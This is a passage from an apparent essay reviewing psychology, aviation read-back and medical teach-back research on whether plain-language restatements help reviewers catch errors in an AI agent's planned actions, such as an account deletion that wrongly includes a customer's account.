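These results all come from laypeople rating scientific explanations. The participants didn't have to find an error in a planned action or decide whether to stop it. An engineer who uses the word "deprovisioning" every day may not be impressed by it, and a reviewer who notices an empty reason may still approve the action. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on explanations from AI systems, recounts a finding by psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience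 is small. Langer's group proposed that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. A reviewer whose last fifty approvals caused no trouble may have no such prompt.

### The easiness effect

Other research suggests that plain wording can make readers overconfident. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, gave laypeople scientific arguments that were easy or difficult to understand. The easy ones persuaded readers more, and made them more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to turn to an expert. Psychologists call this the *easiness effect*. It is a problem because understanding a medical text doesn't equip someone to judge whether it is right.

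Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes the same effect with real journalism. In the study, 73 German adults advised an imaginary friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They agreed more with claims backed by articles from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*, than with claims backed by digests written for experts, and they felt less need to ask an expert. But a tabloid article differs from a medical digest in much more than vocabulary.

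Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, made a cleaner comparison by translating technical terms and abbreviations into familiar words. Their readers were 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four texts, two that fitted this belief and two that blamed natural causes. The students then gave these average ratings, from 1 to 7:

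| | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording made a statistically significant difference only when the text matched what the students already believed. A reviewer who expects the agent to be right is in a similar position, so plain wording may make that reviewer less careful.

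Warnings don't seem to remove the easiness effect, in which people find simpler explanations more credible. In *Watch Out* (2022), Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler gave 41 people invented health claims, some with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings made readers more sceptical, but the easy versions kept their advantage. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology studies. Students who watched plain-language versions found the research more credible than those who watched scientific ones (5.16 against 4.56) and felt better able to evaluate it (3.52 against 3.11). Showing students a four-and-a-half-minute video about the easiness effect beforehand made no difference.

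However, the effect may be less robust than these studies suggest. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, varied the amount of jargon in a text for 1,192 readers and couldn't reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding it. Readers of the plainer text just thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill. The sample was nearly seven times as large as Salzmann's, so the result deserves a lot of weight. The effect may be small or appear only when the difficult version is very difficult.

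Higher confidence can be justified. The 166 readers in *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* understood plain-language summaries of psychology papers more accurately than the scientific abstracts, so they had reason to feel more confident. Most of these studies measured how confident people felt without checking how often they were right. The experiment with invented health claims gives the clearest evidence of harm, since any extra agreement with the claims was a mistake, but it had only 41 readers.

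### What to expect from a plain restatement

Jargon made explanations more satisfying in one set of experiments and less convincing in another. The main difference is in what the explanations contained. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon helped only circular explanations. When they substituted it into complete ones, satisfaction fell by 0.39 points, the direction the easiness effect would predict. The climate texts were about 240 words long and described a mechanism, so they were closer to the complete explanations than to the circular ones.

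The two groups also asked about different things. People can find an explanation that uses a term like "charged leptons" satisfying and still want to ask a physicist. In their first three experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made readers more eager to consult an expert.

A reader can find a circular explanation by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing anything about candy. A false explanation may have no gap at all, and then the reader needs knowledge from outside the text. Plain words should therefore help more with missing reasons than with wrong ones. None of these experiments used restatements of planned actions, but for the account deletion they suggest something like this:

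| Plain restatement | Example of the reason given | Likely effect, compared with technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | "I checked the staff list, and our engineers made all 412 accounts as trials" | Easier to follow, and the reviewer is rightly readier to approve |
| Circular | "These accounts are due for removal" | The reviewer is likelier to notice that there is no reason |
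| Complete but wrong | The same sentence about the staff list, when one account belongs to Testa, a customer | Easier to follow, and the reviewer may be wrongly readier to approve |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the same sentence can be right or wrong and readers have to check the accounts to find out which. The evidence is mixed on whether plain wording discourages such checking. After easy texts that fitted their beliefs, the climate students were less inclined to seek further information (5.02 against 5.63). But Salzmann and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much people wanted to read or watch more, and *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* found more interest in the full paper after a plain summary. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025), an experiment on office communication, found that jargon made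 employees less likely to seek information.

If the restatement gave both the agent's search rule and the reason, the reviewer could at least compare them without technical knowledge.

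## What people notice when they explain something themselves

The person who writes the restatement has the first chance to catch the Testa mistake. According to premise 2, writers notice which steps are missing when they have to supply them. Psychologists have studied something similar for more than twenty years, mostly using everyday objects such as zippers, toilets and can openers.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, who repeated most of it with 83 students, give more detail on the later steps:

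1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7 by looking at examples of different levels of understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand each item on a list. Rozenblit and Keil's list had 48.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of a few items (four in the original), and rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber. Then they rate themselves again.
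5. They read an expert's explanation. In the light of it, they rate how well they understood the item before reading, and then how well they understand it now.

People usually rate their understanding of something lower after they try to explain it. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, had 51 students explain five devices, and the average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. In two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a calculation that Gaviria and Corredor cite. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people, so there is little doubt that it exists. But it varies a lot between devices. In Wilson and Marsh's study, 65% of students lowered their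 rating after explaining a zipper, but only 39% did after explaining a flush toilet, and 31% raised it.

All these ratings measure confidence. None of the participants had a flawed plan to fix. A writer could feel less sure of a deletion plan and still leave the bad search rule in it.

### Why an action is more like cooking pasta than like a zipper

Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller drop for facts and film plots than for devices, and none for procedures such as cooking pasta. They suggested several reasons. People can watch a zipper close, so they mistake what they can see for what they could describe. They can say that the slider joins the teeth, which feels like an explanation but leaves out how the teeth lock. They seldom have to explain a zipper, and it is hard to tell when such an explanation is complete. By contrast, the name of a capital city either comes to mind or doesn't.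 People who cook pasta have carried out the steps themselves and know how it should turn out.

The rating question may also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a device may be rating how well they can use it, but they are then asked to explain how it works inside.

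Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told some of their students to rate how well they understood the "physical-mechanical workings" of each device. For these students, the drop in ratings after explaining was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller, and it disappeared for the air pump. So part of the classic effect comes from people interpreting the question differently the second time. This confusion is less likely with a procedure, because knowing how to do it is nearly the same as knowing its steps.

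Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion of understanding for film plots or common procedures. Meyers's thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports an illusion for film plots but also finds none for common procedures. This is a problem for premise 2, because an action such as deleting accounts is closer to a procedure than to a device.

Suppose an engineer at the company explains how the agent will remove the test accounts. It searches the accounts from 2025 for names that contain "test", counts them and erases them. These steps are complete, and the engineer would probably finish the explanation as confident as before. But the plan wrongly assumes that only trial accounts have such names. Anyone who tries to explain the mechanism, in this case how the search distinguishes a trial account from a customer's, will find that it can't. The restatement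 should therefore probably explain why the rule picks out the right accounts, as well as list the steps, if the writer is to notice any flaw.

Researchers tested familiar procedures, but people may well overrate how well they understand a procedure they have never carried out or know only from an agent's proposal.

Knowing the field may not prevent overconfidence either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding by Fisher and Keil that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own training, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A database engineer might therefore be especially likely to overestimate how well they can explain a database search.

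It is less clear whether being mentally busy makes the illusion worse. Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 students to rate their understanding of events in their country's history, some under time pressure while remembering patterns of dots and strings of syllables. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion. A later exploratory analysis did link poor performance on the memory tasks to a larger illusion, but that could reflect differences between the students.

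Seeing a device's parts can also lower people's confidence that they understand it. Zemla and Corral had 329 students rate their understanding of 41 devices shown in photographs. Ratings averaged 5.37 among students who saw the whole device and 4.22 among those who saw it with its parts exposed. That 1.15-point difference is bigger than the drop Wilson and Marsh got from making people write, although the scales and samples were different. If the same is true of actions, showing an engineer the search rule beside the list of 412 names might reduce unwarranted confidence as much as a restatement would. The engineer would also see Testa's name and could recognise it.

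### A particular gap or general humility

For premise 2 to hold, people must discover *which* step is missing. But people's ratings of their own understanding could also fall because failing at one explanation makes them feel ignorant in general. Meyers and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking people to explain one item and then re-rate six. Ratings also fell for the five they hadn't explained. Meyers found the same pattern in several thesis experiments, in which people thought they understood speedometers less well after explaining helicopters or zippers.

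Some of the drop occurs when people don't produce an explanation themselves. Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that in two of the 2023 experiments, a comparison group only copied out an explanation. Their ratings also fell, though by significantly less.

Wilson also criticises the design, because people re-rated all six items on one page, which may have led them to compare the items with each other. In Wilson and Marsh (2024), *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, 69 students explained six household devices, re-rating each one straight after explaining it. They then re-rated six more devices that they hadn't explained. These are the approximate average ratings, worked out from the published figures:

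| | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six explained devices | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Six unexplained devices | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

Students' ratings fell more for the devices they hadn't explained than for the ones they had. The choice of devices can't be the reason, because half of the students explained one set of six and half explained the other. The order of the tasks may account for some of the difference, since every student rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that the drop mainly reflects gaps students found in particular explanations.

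General humility wouldn't help much with a flawed plan, because it makes people more likely to object without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones. An engineer humbled by failing to explain a zipper may be more doubtful about the deletion, but would be just as doubtful if the search rule were correct. To fix the rule, the engineer has to see that the letters t-e-s-t are only weakly linked to the trial accounts.

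Some evidence suggests that people also find particular gaps. In their 2023 experiment, Wilson and Marsh counted the causal links in each explanation (statements that one part acts on another). Students whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more, and so did students who thought they had left out important parts. In the 2024 experiment, students' ratings fell by a further 0.36 points for every 10 percentage points less complete they judged an explanation to be.

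Neither the number of links nor the sense of completeness significantly predicted the drop for unexplained devices. That analysis was much less precise, so a weaker relationship could still exist. But Meyers's thesis reports a similar result. Meyers had ChatGPT score the explanations and compared the scores with how well people had thought they understood each item. The more people had overrated themselves, the more their ratings fell, but only for the items they had explained. Meyers concludes that explaining makes people notice gaps in what they explained and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

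Wilson mentions another possible cause, *regression to the mean*, which is the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. This would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it shouldn't reduce the average for a whole list unless the researchers had picked items with unusually high ratings. It also wouldn't explain why procedures are different.

In the 2023 experiment, Wilson and Marsh asked the students how complete and how accurate they thought their explanations were. Judged completeness predicted the drop in ratings, and judged accuracy added nothing significant. The two judgements were strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate, but the result fits the idea that explaining exposes missing steps more readily than false ones. For example, "I will erase the accounts from 2025 with 'test' in their names, because our engineers made them to try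 out the software" has no missing step, but the reason it gives is wrong about one account.

### Feeling less sure without changing course

Writers who notice that they understand less than they thought still have to act on it. In the best-known test of this, *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how a policy would work. People then rated their own understanding lower, and their views on the policy became more moderate. Neither happened when people only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy.

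The contrast between mechanisms and reasons would help in designing restatements. If asked "Why do we want to remove these accounts?", the engineer could fluently give reasons (they are clutter, and nobody uses them) without thinking about the search rule.

However, the change in people's views hasn't replicated well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts and records both as failures. In one, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but none of the key effects on their political positions was statistically significant.

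Sloman, who took part in the original research, and Vives have since argued that explaining a policy moderates people's views when they judge it by its consequences, but not when it touches values they refuse to trade off. If so, explaining a plan to delete trial accounts should moderate people's views of it, since the plan involves no such values. But the replications show that confidence can fall while the decision stays the same, so a drop in confidence is poor evidence that a restatement would have stopped a bad action.

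### Getting the explanation from a chatbot

When an AI agent writes the restatement, the person only reads it. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) examined how this affects people's sense of understanding. They divided 102 university students into three groups and gave them four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions, and it returned explanations prepared in advance. Another read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from. The third got no explanations.

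All the students predicted how good an explanation they could give, then wrote one and rated it. Scores dropped most from prediction to rating among students who had used the chatbot. On a 7-point scale, their drop was 0.90 points larger than that of students who had read nothing, and 0.54 points larger than that of students who had read the same texts directly.

The chatbot users' explanations were more disappointing to them. They were also less accurate than those of the students who had read the texts directly, according to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment. Perhaps the chatbot users read less carefully. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another possible reason, that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

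The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each group had only about 34 students. But the experiment suggests that reading an agent's restatement is no substitute for writing one. A reviewer could read "I will erase every account made in 2025 whose name has 'test' in it" and feel able to explain the deletion, and wouldn't discover that they can't until they tried.

### Rubber ducks and self-explanation

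A well-known habit among programmers comes closer to finding errors. In *The Pragmatic Programmer*, Andrew Hunt and David Thomas describe a programmer explaining faulty code to a rubber duck. The programmer says what the code is supposed to do, then explains what it actually does, line by line, until the difference becomes obvious. The University of Sydney's *Stuck on a problem?* (2025) gives a household example, in which someone assembling furniture recites the steps to a partner and stops at "join BC with D" after realising they never did it.

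Unlike most restatements, the duck method has the programmer read out the code itself. An agent may instead write its restatement from the plan. Explaining the actual deletion command line by line could therefore catch errors that a description of the plan would miss, such as a command that also covers accounts from 2026.

The evidence for rubber duck debugging is thin. The Sydney article supports the method with anecdotes and with experiments by Fiorella and Mayer, who found that students understand a lesson better, and for longer, if they prepare to teach it and then teach it. Those experiments tested learning and didn't compare programmers who talk to a duck with programmers who spend the same time rereading their code. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the talking helps, and some of the method's successes may come just from slowing down or looking again.

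The most closely related practice with solid experimental evidence is *self-explanation*, in which learners explain each step of a text or worked example to themselves. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded a small group of students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps and had noticed more often that they didn't understand something, while the weaker students tended to think they understood. This finding closely resembles premise 2, though the better students may have known more to begin with.

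Chi's group then ran an experiment, published in 1994, in which they asked 14 pupils to explain each sentence of a text on blood circulation and had another 10 read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved by 32% on a test, against 22% for the others. So prompting people to explain a text can help them learn more than a second reading does, although 24 pupils is a small sample.

In this experiment the text was correct, and the pupils had to work out why. Someone who explains a flawed plan by looking for reasons it is right may find a good reason for a bad step. For instance, a writer asked why the search covers names containing "test" might answer that engineers label their trial accounts that way, which is true and makes the rule look sound.

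### When explaining hides the exception

Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder describe a related hazard in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). In two experiments, one with man-made objects and one with people, participants learned which of two categories each example belonged to. When an obvious pattern fitted most of the examples but had exceptions, participants who had to explain why the examples belonged to their categories learned less well than those who didn't. The researchers think that explaining makes people look for broad patterns, which helps when a pattern has no exceptions but hinders learning otherwise.

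The Testa case has this structure. If one of the 412 accounts belongs to Testa and engineers made the rest, the rule "accounts with 'test' in their names are trial accounts" is right for 411 of them. A writer who has to explain why the accounts should be removed will probably settle on that rule, and may then be less likely to notice the account that doesn't fit it. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because many harmful actions follow a rule that is nearly always right.

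The wording of the request might make a difference. These three questions about the same plan ask for different things:

| Question to the writer | Answer it invites | Chance of exposing the Testa problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Why should these accounts go?" | A reason, such as "our engineers no longer need them" | Poor |
| "How does the search pick out trial accounts?" | A mechanism, such as "it looks for 'test' in the name" | Better |
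| "Which customer's account could this search pick up by mistake?" | An exception | Probably best |

The last column is a guess based on the studies above, none of which used plans like this one. The last question also contains a hint about what sort of error to look for, which nobody will have for every kind of mistake.

### The missing comparison

The experiments in this section don't show that simple words help, even where explaining does. None of them gave two groups the same thing to explain and limited the vocabulary of only one. The people who wrote about zippers and toilets could use any words they liked. In their experiments on jargon, Cruz and Lombrozo varied the wording people read before writing, but let them choose their own words when they wrote. If an engineer finds the Testa problem while restating the plan in common words, the effort of explaining it may be the only reason.

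*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) describes a program that questions physics students about everyday situations without telling them whether they are right. If an answer looks copied or sounds like a textbook, the program asks the student to say it again without physics terms, at most twice in a conversation. Cho reasons that students can't explain a borrowed answer coherently in everyday words.

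In Cho's example, a student reveals a particular misconception by saying in plain words that an object keeps going "because it still has push in it". If the program repeated this back as "because it retains momentum", the correct term would hide the misconception. An agent that turns an engineer's rough description of a faulty plan into polished technical language could hide the plan's flaws in the same way.

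The rule is a design choice, though, and not yet evidence that the method works. No real students have used the program. Cho tested it on simulated students, using language models from the same family as the ones that asked the questions to play them from scripts. One simulated student, which pasted in ready-made answers, scored 4 out of 6 with an early version. In six runs with later versions, it scored 0 or 1 four times and 3 twice. But Cho credits the lower scores to the request for plain words together with follow-up questions that challenged the answer, so these results can't show what the plain words contributed.

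To test whether simple language exposes flawed reasoning, researchers could give people plans to check, half of them flawed, and assign each person to reread the plan, restate it in any words, or restate it using only common words. Both restating groups would have to cover the same details, including the rule and its exceptions, so that differences in how much they said didn't affect the results. The researchers would count how many flawed plans people corrected and how many sound ones they needlessly changed. If people corrected 40% of the flaws when restating in any words and 55% when using only common words, a study with one flawed plan per person would need about 170 people with a flawed plan in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

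## Read-back of instructions in aviation and medicine

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions before carrying them out, and the controllers listen for mistakes. This is a good test of premise 4, that the person checking a restatement knows what was intended and has the time and attention to compare the two. A controller who has just told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet knows the correct altitude and needs only a few seconds to check it. If controllers miss errors even under these conditions, people will probably miss more when checking is harder.

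The exchange has four steps:

1. The controller gives an instruction, such as "turn left heading two one zero".
2. The pilot repeats it and adds the aircraft's call sign. This is the *read-back*.
3. The controller listens for errors in the repetition. This is the *hear-back*.
4. If something is wrong, the controller repeats the instruction, or just the faulty part, and the pilot reads it back again.

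According to *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017), US controllers must make sure that a pilot's read-back is correct. They must also obtain a read-back of any instruction to "hold short", which means stopping before a given point, such as a runway. Pilots sometimes answer other instructions with only "roger", especially when the frequency is busy.

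Read-backs have to be short because everyone on a frequency shares it. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) found in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* that speech filled 35% of ten hours of recordings and 64% of the busiest hour. Standard phrases save time and, like the approved words of Simplified Technical English, have fixed meanings. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) point out in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* that "three five zero" could be a heading, an altitude or a speed unless a word such as "heading" or "knots" identifies it. When pilots leave that word out, a read-back such as "down to two five zero" could acknowledge either a lower speed or a lower altitude.

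### What the tapes recorded

In the 1990s, US government researchers began counting these errors on recordings of ordinary traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered eight centres that handle aircraft between airports. The 47 usable hours of tape contained 5,032 transmissions by controllers, including 3,576 clearances, which are instructions to change altitude or radio frequency, for example. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered ten airport control towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control, which guides aircraft into and out of the airspace around busy airports. The Kansas City recordings, from June 2016, give a newer baseline for traffic between airports.

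| Recordings | Hours | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Corrected | Uncorrected per 10,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route centres | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 24 (89%) | 8 |
| Towers | 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 12 (63%) | 8 |
| Approach control | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 49 (60%) | 34 |
| Kansas City centre | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 17 |

The last column comes from multiplying two proportions. For approach control:

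- Wrong read-backs per instruction: 81 ÷ 9,409 = 0.0086, or 86 per 10,000.
- Share that controllers left uncorrected: 32 ÷ 81 = 0.395.
- Wrong read-backs that passed: 0.0086 × 0.395 = 0.0034, or 34 per 10,000.

Hear-back corrected about 60% of the errors that read-back exposed. With only 32 uncorrected errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 23 to 48 per 10,000. The Kansas City figure is much less certain because it is based on only two errors.

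These rates exclude mishearings that the pilot never read back. Pilots did not read back 14% of messages in approach control and about 35% in the towers. One en route pilot answered a frequency change with just "roger", then had to call back to ask for the right frequency.

In signal detection terms, the approach controllers had a hit rate of 60%. Their d′ can't be calculated because the published counts don't include false alarms, in which a controller "corrects" a read-back that was right. If that happened once in 1,000 correct read-backs, d′ would be about 3.4. In Yan's study, people judging whether an assistant's actions went beyond its task had a d′ of about 1.8. It would make sense for controllers to do better, because they can compare the read-back with an exact original.

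### Longer instructions

Cardosi counted the pieces of information in each instruction, such as a new altitude or a direction of turn. On the en route tapes, pilots got 0.4% of instructions with one piece wrong, 0.7% of those with three and 1.4% of those with four. Instructions with five or more pieces made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. In approach control, the error rate rose from 0.7% for one piece to 3.6% for five, though it was lower for the longest messages.

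In the towers, the length of an instruction made little difference. Cardosi suggests that pilots near an airport can predict much of what the tower will tell them, and may be more ready to write it down. Nine details that a pilot expects may be easier to remember than four that the pilot doesn't.

The recordings contain too few uncorrected errors to show whether controllers also miss more errors in long messages, but controllers did miss some kinds of error more often than others. Cardosi and colleagues found that approach controllers failed to correct 21% of wrong altitudes and 24% of wrong frequencies, but 50% of wrong speeds and 55% of wrong headings. They suggest that altitudes and frequencies are easier to check because controllers assign the same ones repeatedly.

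The account deletion example from earlier sections has at least five important details. If someone had to hear and remember them all, the aviation figures would suggest splitting them up. The comparison is only rough, because a reviewer can reread a written restatement.

Pilots also catch many problems themselves. Across the four sets of recordings, pilots asked controllers to repeat all or part of a message 284 times, while controllers corrected 92 wrong read-backs. Not every request prevented an error, but a person who notices their own doubt may do more for safety than the listener. Cardosi warns that some pilots read back their best guess and hope the controller will catch it if it is wrong. A safeguard can make people less careful if they expect someone else to find their mistakes, and the controllers missed up to 40% of wrong read-backs.

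### How strictly to count

Ten years later, Prinzo and colleagues analysed 52 hours of recordings from the five busiest US approach control facilities and got far worse results. They found faults in 6.2% of read-backs and reported that controllers left 665 of 723 errors (92%) uncorrected.

Most of the difference comes from the scoring. Nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions, such as "eighty knots" for "one eight zero knots". When Prinzo and colleagues counted more leniently, the rate of faulty read-backs fell to 1.3%, much closer to the rates in the earlier studies. Controllers corrected only 8 of the 461 omissions, probably because they understood most of the shortened read-backs.

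Pilots replaced a number with a different one in 128 cases, and controllers corrected only 38 of them, or 30%. Some of the substitutions may have been harmless slang or rounding, but others could have sent an aircraft to the wrong altitude. The error rate rose with the number of topics in a message, from 3.8% for one topic to 8.5% for three and 25.7% for four.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, applied the same method to en route traffic. Only 29% of pilots' read-backs were complete and correct, with every standard word in place. Another 67% contained only omissions, nearly always of a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. The remaining 4% changed or reordered something. Prinzo and colleagues compare the omissions to remembering the gist of a conversation rather than its exact words. They recommend at most three topics per message,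 with route changes sent separately.

A check that requires exact wording will flag many differences that don't matter. If the check requires only the same gist, someone has to decide which differences are important.

### Hearing what was expected

A tower controller told a pilot, "change runway, one six left, cleared to land". The pilot read back, "cleared to land one six right". Cardosi gives this as an example of pilots hearing what they expect to hear. The pilot had been preparing to land on the right-hand runway and seems to have heard the clearance but missed the change. The trade magazine Wings describes the same problem in pilots who fly one route several times a day. They may hear the usual altitude when the controller has assigned a different one, and not believe they misheard until someone plays them the tape.

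Expectation affects the listener in the same way. Radio speech is quick and often unclear, so people use what they already know to work out what they hear. Controllers can check a read-back because they know exactly what it should be, but that knowledge can also make a wrong word sound right. People have a similar problem when they proofread their own writing.

On one tape, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots, and the pilot swapped the two numbers when reading them back. The controller didn't notice. The read-back would have sounded nearly right, because it included both numbers and both ended in "ten". On another tape, the controller gave a speed of 200 knots and an altimeter setting of 2997, and the pilot read back 300 knots and 2977. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed the speed. The controller may already have been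 thinking about the next aircraft, which Cardosi notes often happens during a read-back.

Sometimes a listener is right to leave an error uncorrected. One pilot, told to cross runway 29 Left, read back "29 Right". The aircraft had just landed on 29 Right and left it, so the tower could guess what the pilot meant. Pilots and controllers used different call signs for the same aircraft in 0.8% to 1% of the messages on the 1990s tapes, and more than half of these mismatches went uncorrected. Controllers could usually tell who was speaking from the voice or the aircraft's position.

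Tapes can't prove that expectation caused any of these errors, because they don't record what anyone was thinking. But the hazard seems likely to apply to written restatements too, and would make it harder to notice when both sides say "test accounts" but mean different things.

### A second listener

Chen and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation studied whether software could catch read-back errors that controllers miss. Their proposed system would transcribe both sides of the radio traffic, match each instruction to its read-back by call sign, and compare their meanings. It would give the controller time to correct an error before raising an alarm. They showed the design to ten retired controllers, who liked the delay but rejected a feature that would suggest what to tell the pilot, because it took too much of the decision away from the controller.

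Software that checks read-backs must recognise the speech and also distinguish important differences from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's JFK airport. In one, a controller told a pilot to turn right onto taxiway Alfa and hold short of Juliet. The pilot repeated both names but left out the right turn, and the controller didn't correct the omission. The pilot had a map of the airport, and a right turn may have been the only sensible way to go. Software that compared only the words would have raised a needless alarm.

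They also estimate how often an uncorrected error leads to a runway incursion, in which an unauthorised aircraft is on a runway. They attribute 129 incursions over six years to read-back errors. They assume one read-back error per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers:

- 500 × 2 × 24 × 365 × 6 ≈ 52.6 million read-back errors
- 40% uncorrected ≈ 21 million
- 21 million ÷ 129 ≈ one incursion per 163,000 uncorrected errors

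The calculation probably understates the risk of each error, because it treats every hour of the day as equally busy and assumes more than twice the error rate in Cardosi's tower tapes, which contain only 19 errors in 48 fairly busy hours. Even so, the risk from a single error is clearly small. Radar, other pilots and the view from the tower give people further chances to notice it. An agent's deletion command may take effect within a second and have no such checks.

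Text messages can remove mishearing. Lennertz and colleagues collected their baseline before Kansas City introduced a system for sending instructions to the cockpit as text. Eight of the nine wrong read-backs in their sample involved radio frequencies, which the system can send. But Lennertz and colleagues point out that controllers can still send the wrong instruction and pilots can still misread a correct one.

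### Read-back in hospitals

Hospitals use read-back for similar reasons. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse over the telephone, and the difference can be fatal if the number is a dose. In the early 2000s the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began requiring staff to write down telephone orders and critical test results, then read them back.

In 2004 Joan Barenfanger and colleagues reported 29 errors in 822 calls on which laboratory staff asked for a read-back, a rate of 3.5%. That is about four times the rate on the approach control tapes, though the two studies counted errors differently. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors someone would have caught anyway or how many would have harmed a patient.

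Reading something back may also help the receiver remember it. In 2014, Matt Boyd, Jennifer Weller and colleagues reported a study of 88 simulated emergencies in which nurses and assistants knew facts about the patient that the anaesthetist called in to help did not. Anaesthetists were about eight times as likely to know a fact afterwards if they read it back as if they made no reply, and about three times as likely if they gave some other spoken reply. But the researchers didn't assign anaesthetists to read facts back or stay silent. Anaesthetists may have read back the facts they were already attending to, so the estimate probably overstates the benefit.

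The best-known evidence that read-back benefits patients comes from I-PASS, a package of measures for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. In its last step, the receiving doctor summarises what they have heard. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% after nine hospitals adopted I-PASS. The study covered 10,740 admissions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the hospitals also introduced a standard order for the information, written handover documents, training and observation with feedback, and the study can't separate the effect of the summary from the effects of these other changes.

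### Repeating the words and understanding them

A patient can read a label aloud and still take the wrong dose. In a 2006 study by Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues, 395 patients looked at prescription labels, including one that read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Among patients with low literacy, 71% could state this instruction correctly, but only 35% could count out the number of tablets to take in a day.

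A read-back would have passed about half of the people who got the instruction right but couldn't act on it. Verbatim repetition tests whether someone received the words. To check understanding, a listener needs something the person couldn't produce by copying, such as a paraphrase, an example or, in this case, four tablets set out on the table.

Clinicians use this idea in *teach-back*. They ask patients to explain in their own words what they will do at home, then correct any mistakes and ask again. Teach-back seems to have been rare in ordinary practice. In a 2003 study, Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded doctors talking to patients with diabetes and low health literacy, and found that the doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12% of new concepts. Patients whose doctors checked tended to have better-controlled blood sugar, but those doctors may have differed in other ways.

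A randomised trial published in 2015 gives stronger evidence. Richard Griffey and colleagues assigned emergency patients with limited health literacy to ordinary discharge instructions or to teach-back. The teach-back group understood their medicines, their care at home and their follow-up appointments better. They didn't rate their own understanding any higher, so the gain wasn't just in confidence. Teach-back also gives patients a second explanation when they get something wrong, so some of the benefit may come from the extra teaching.

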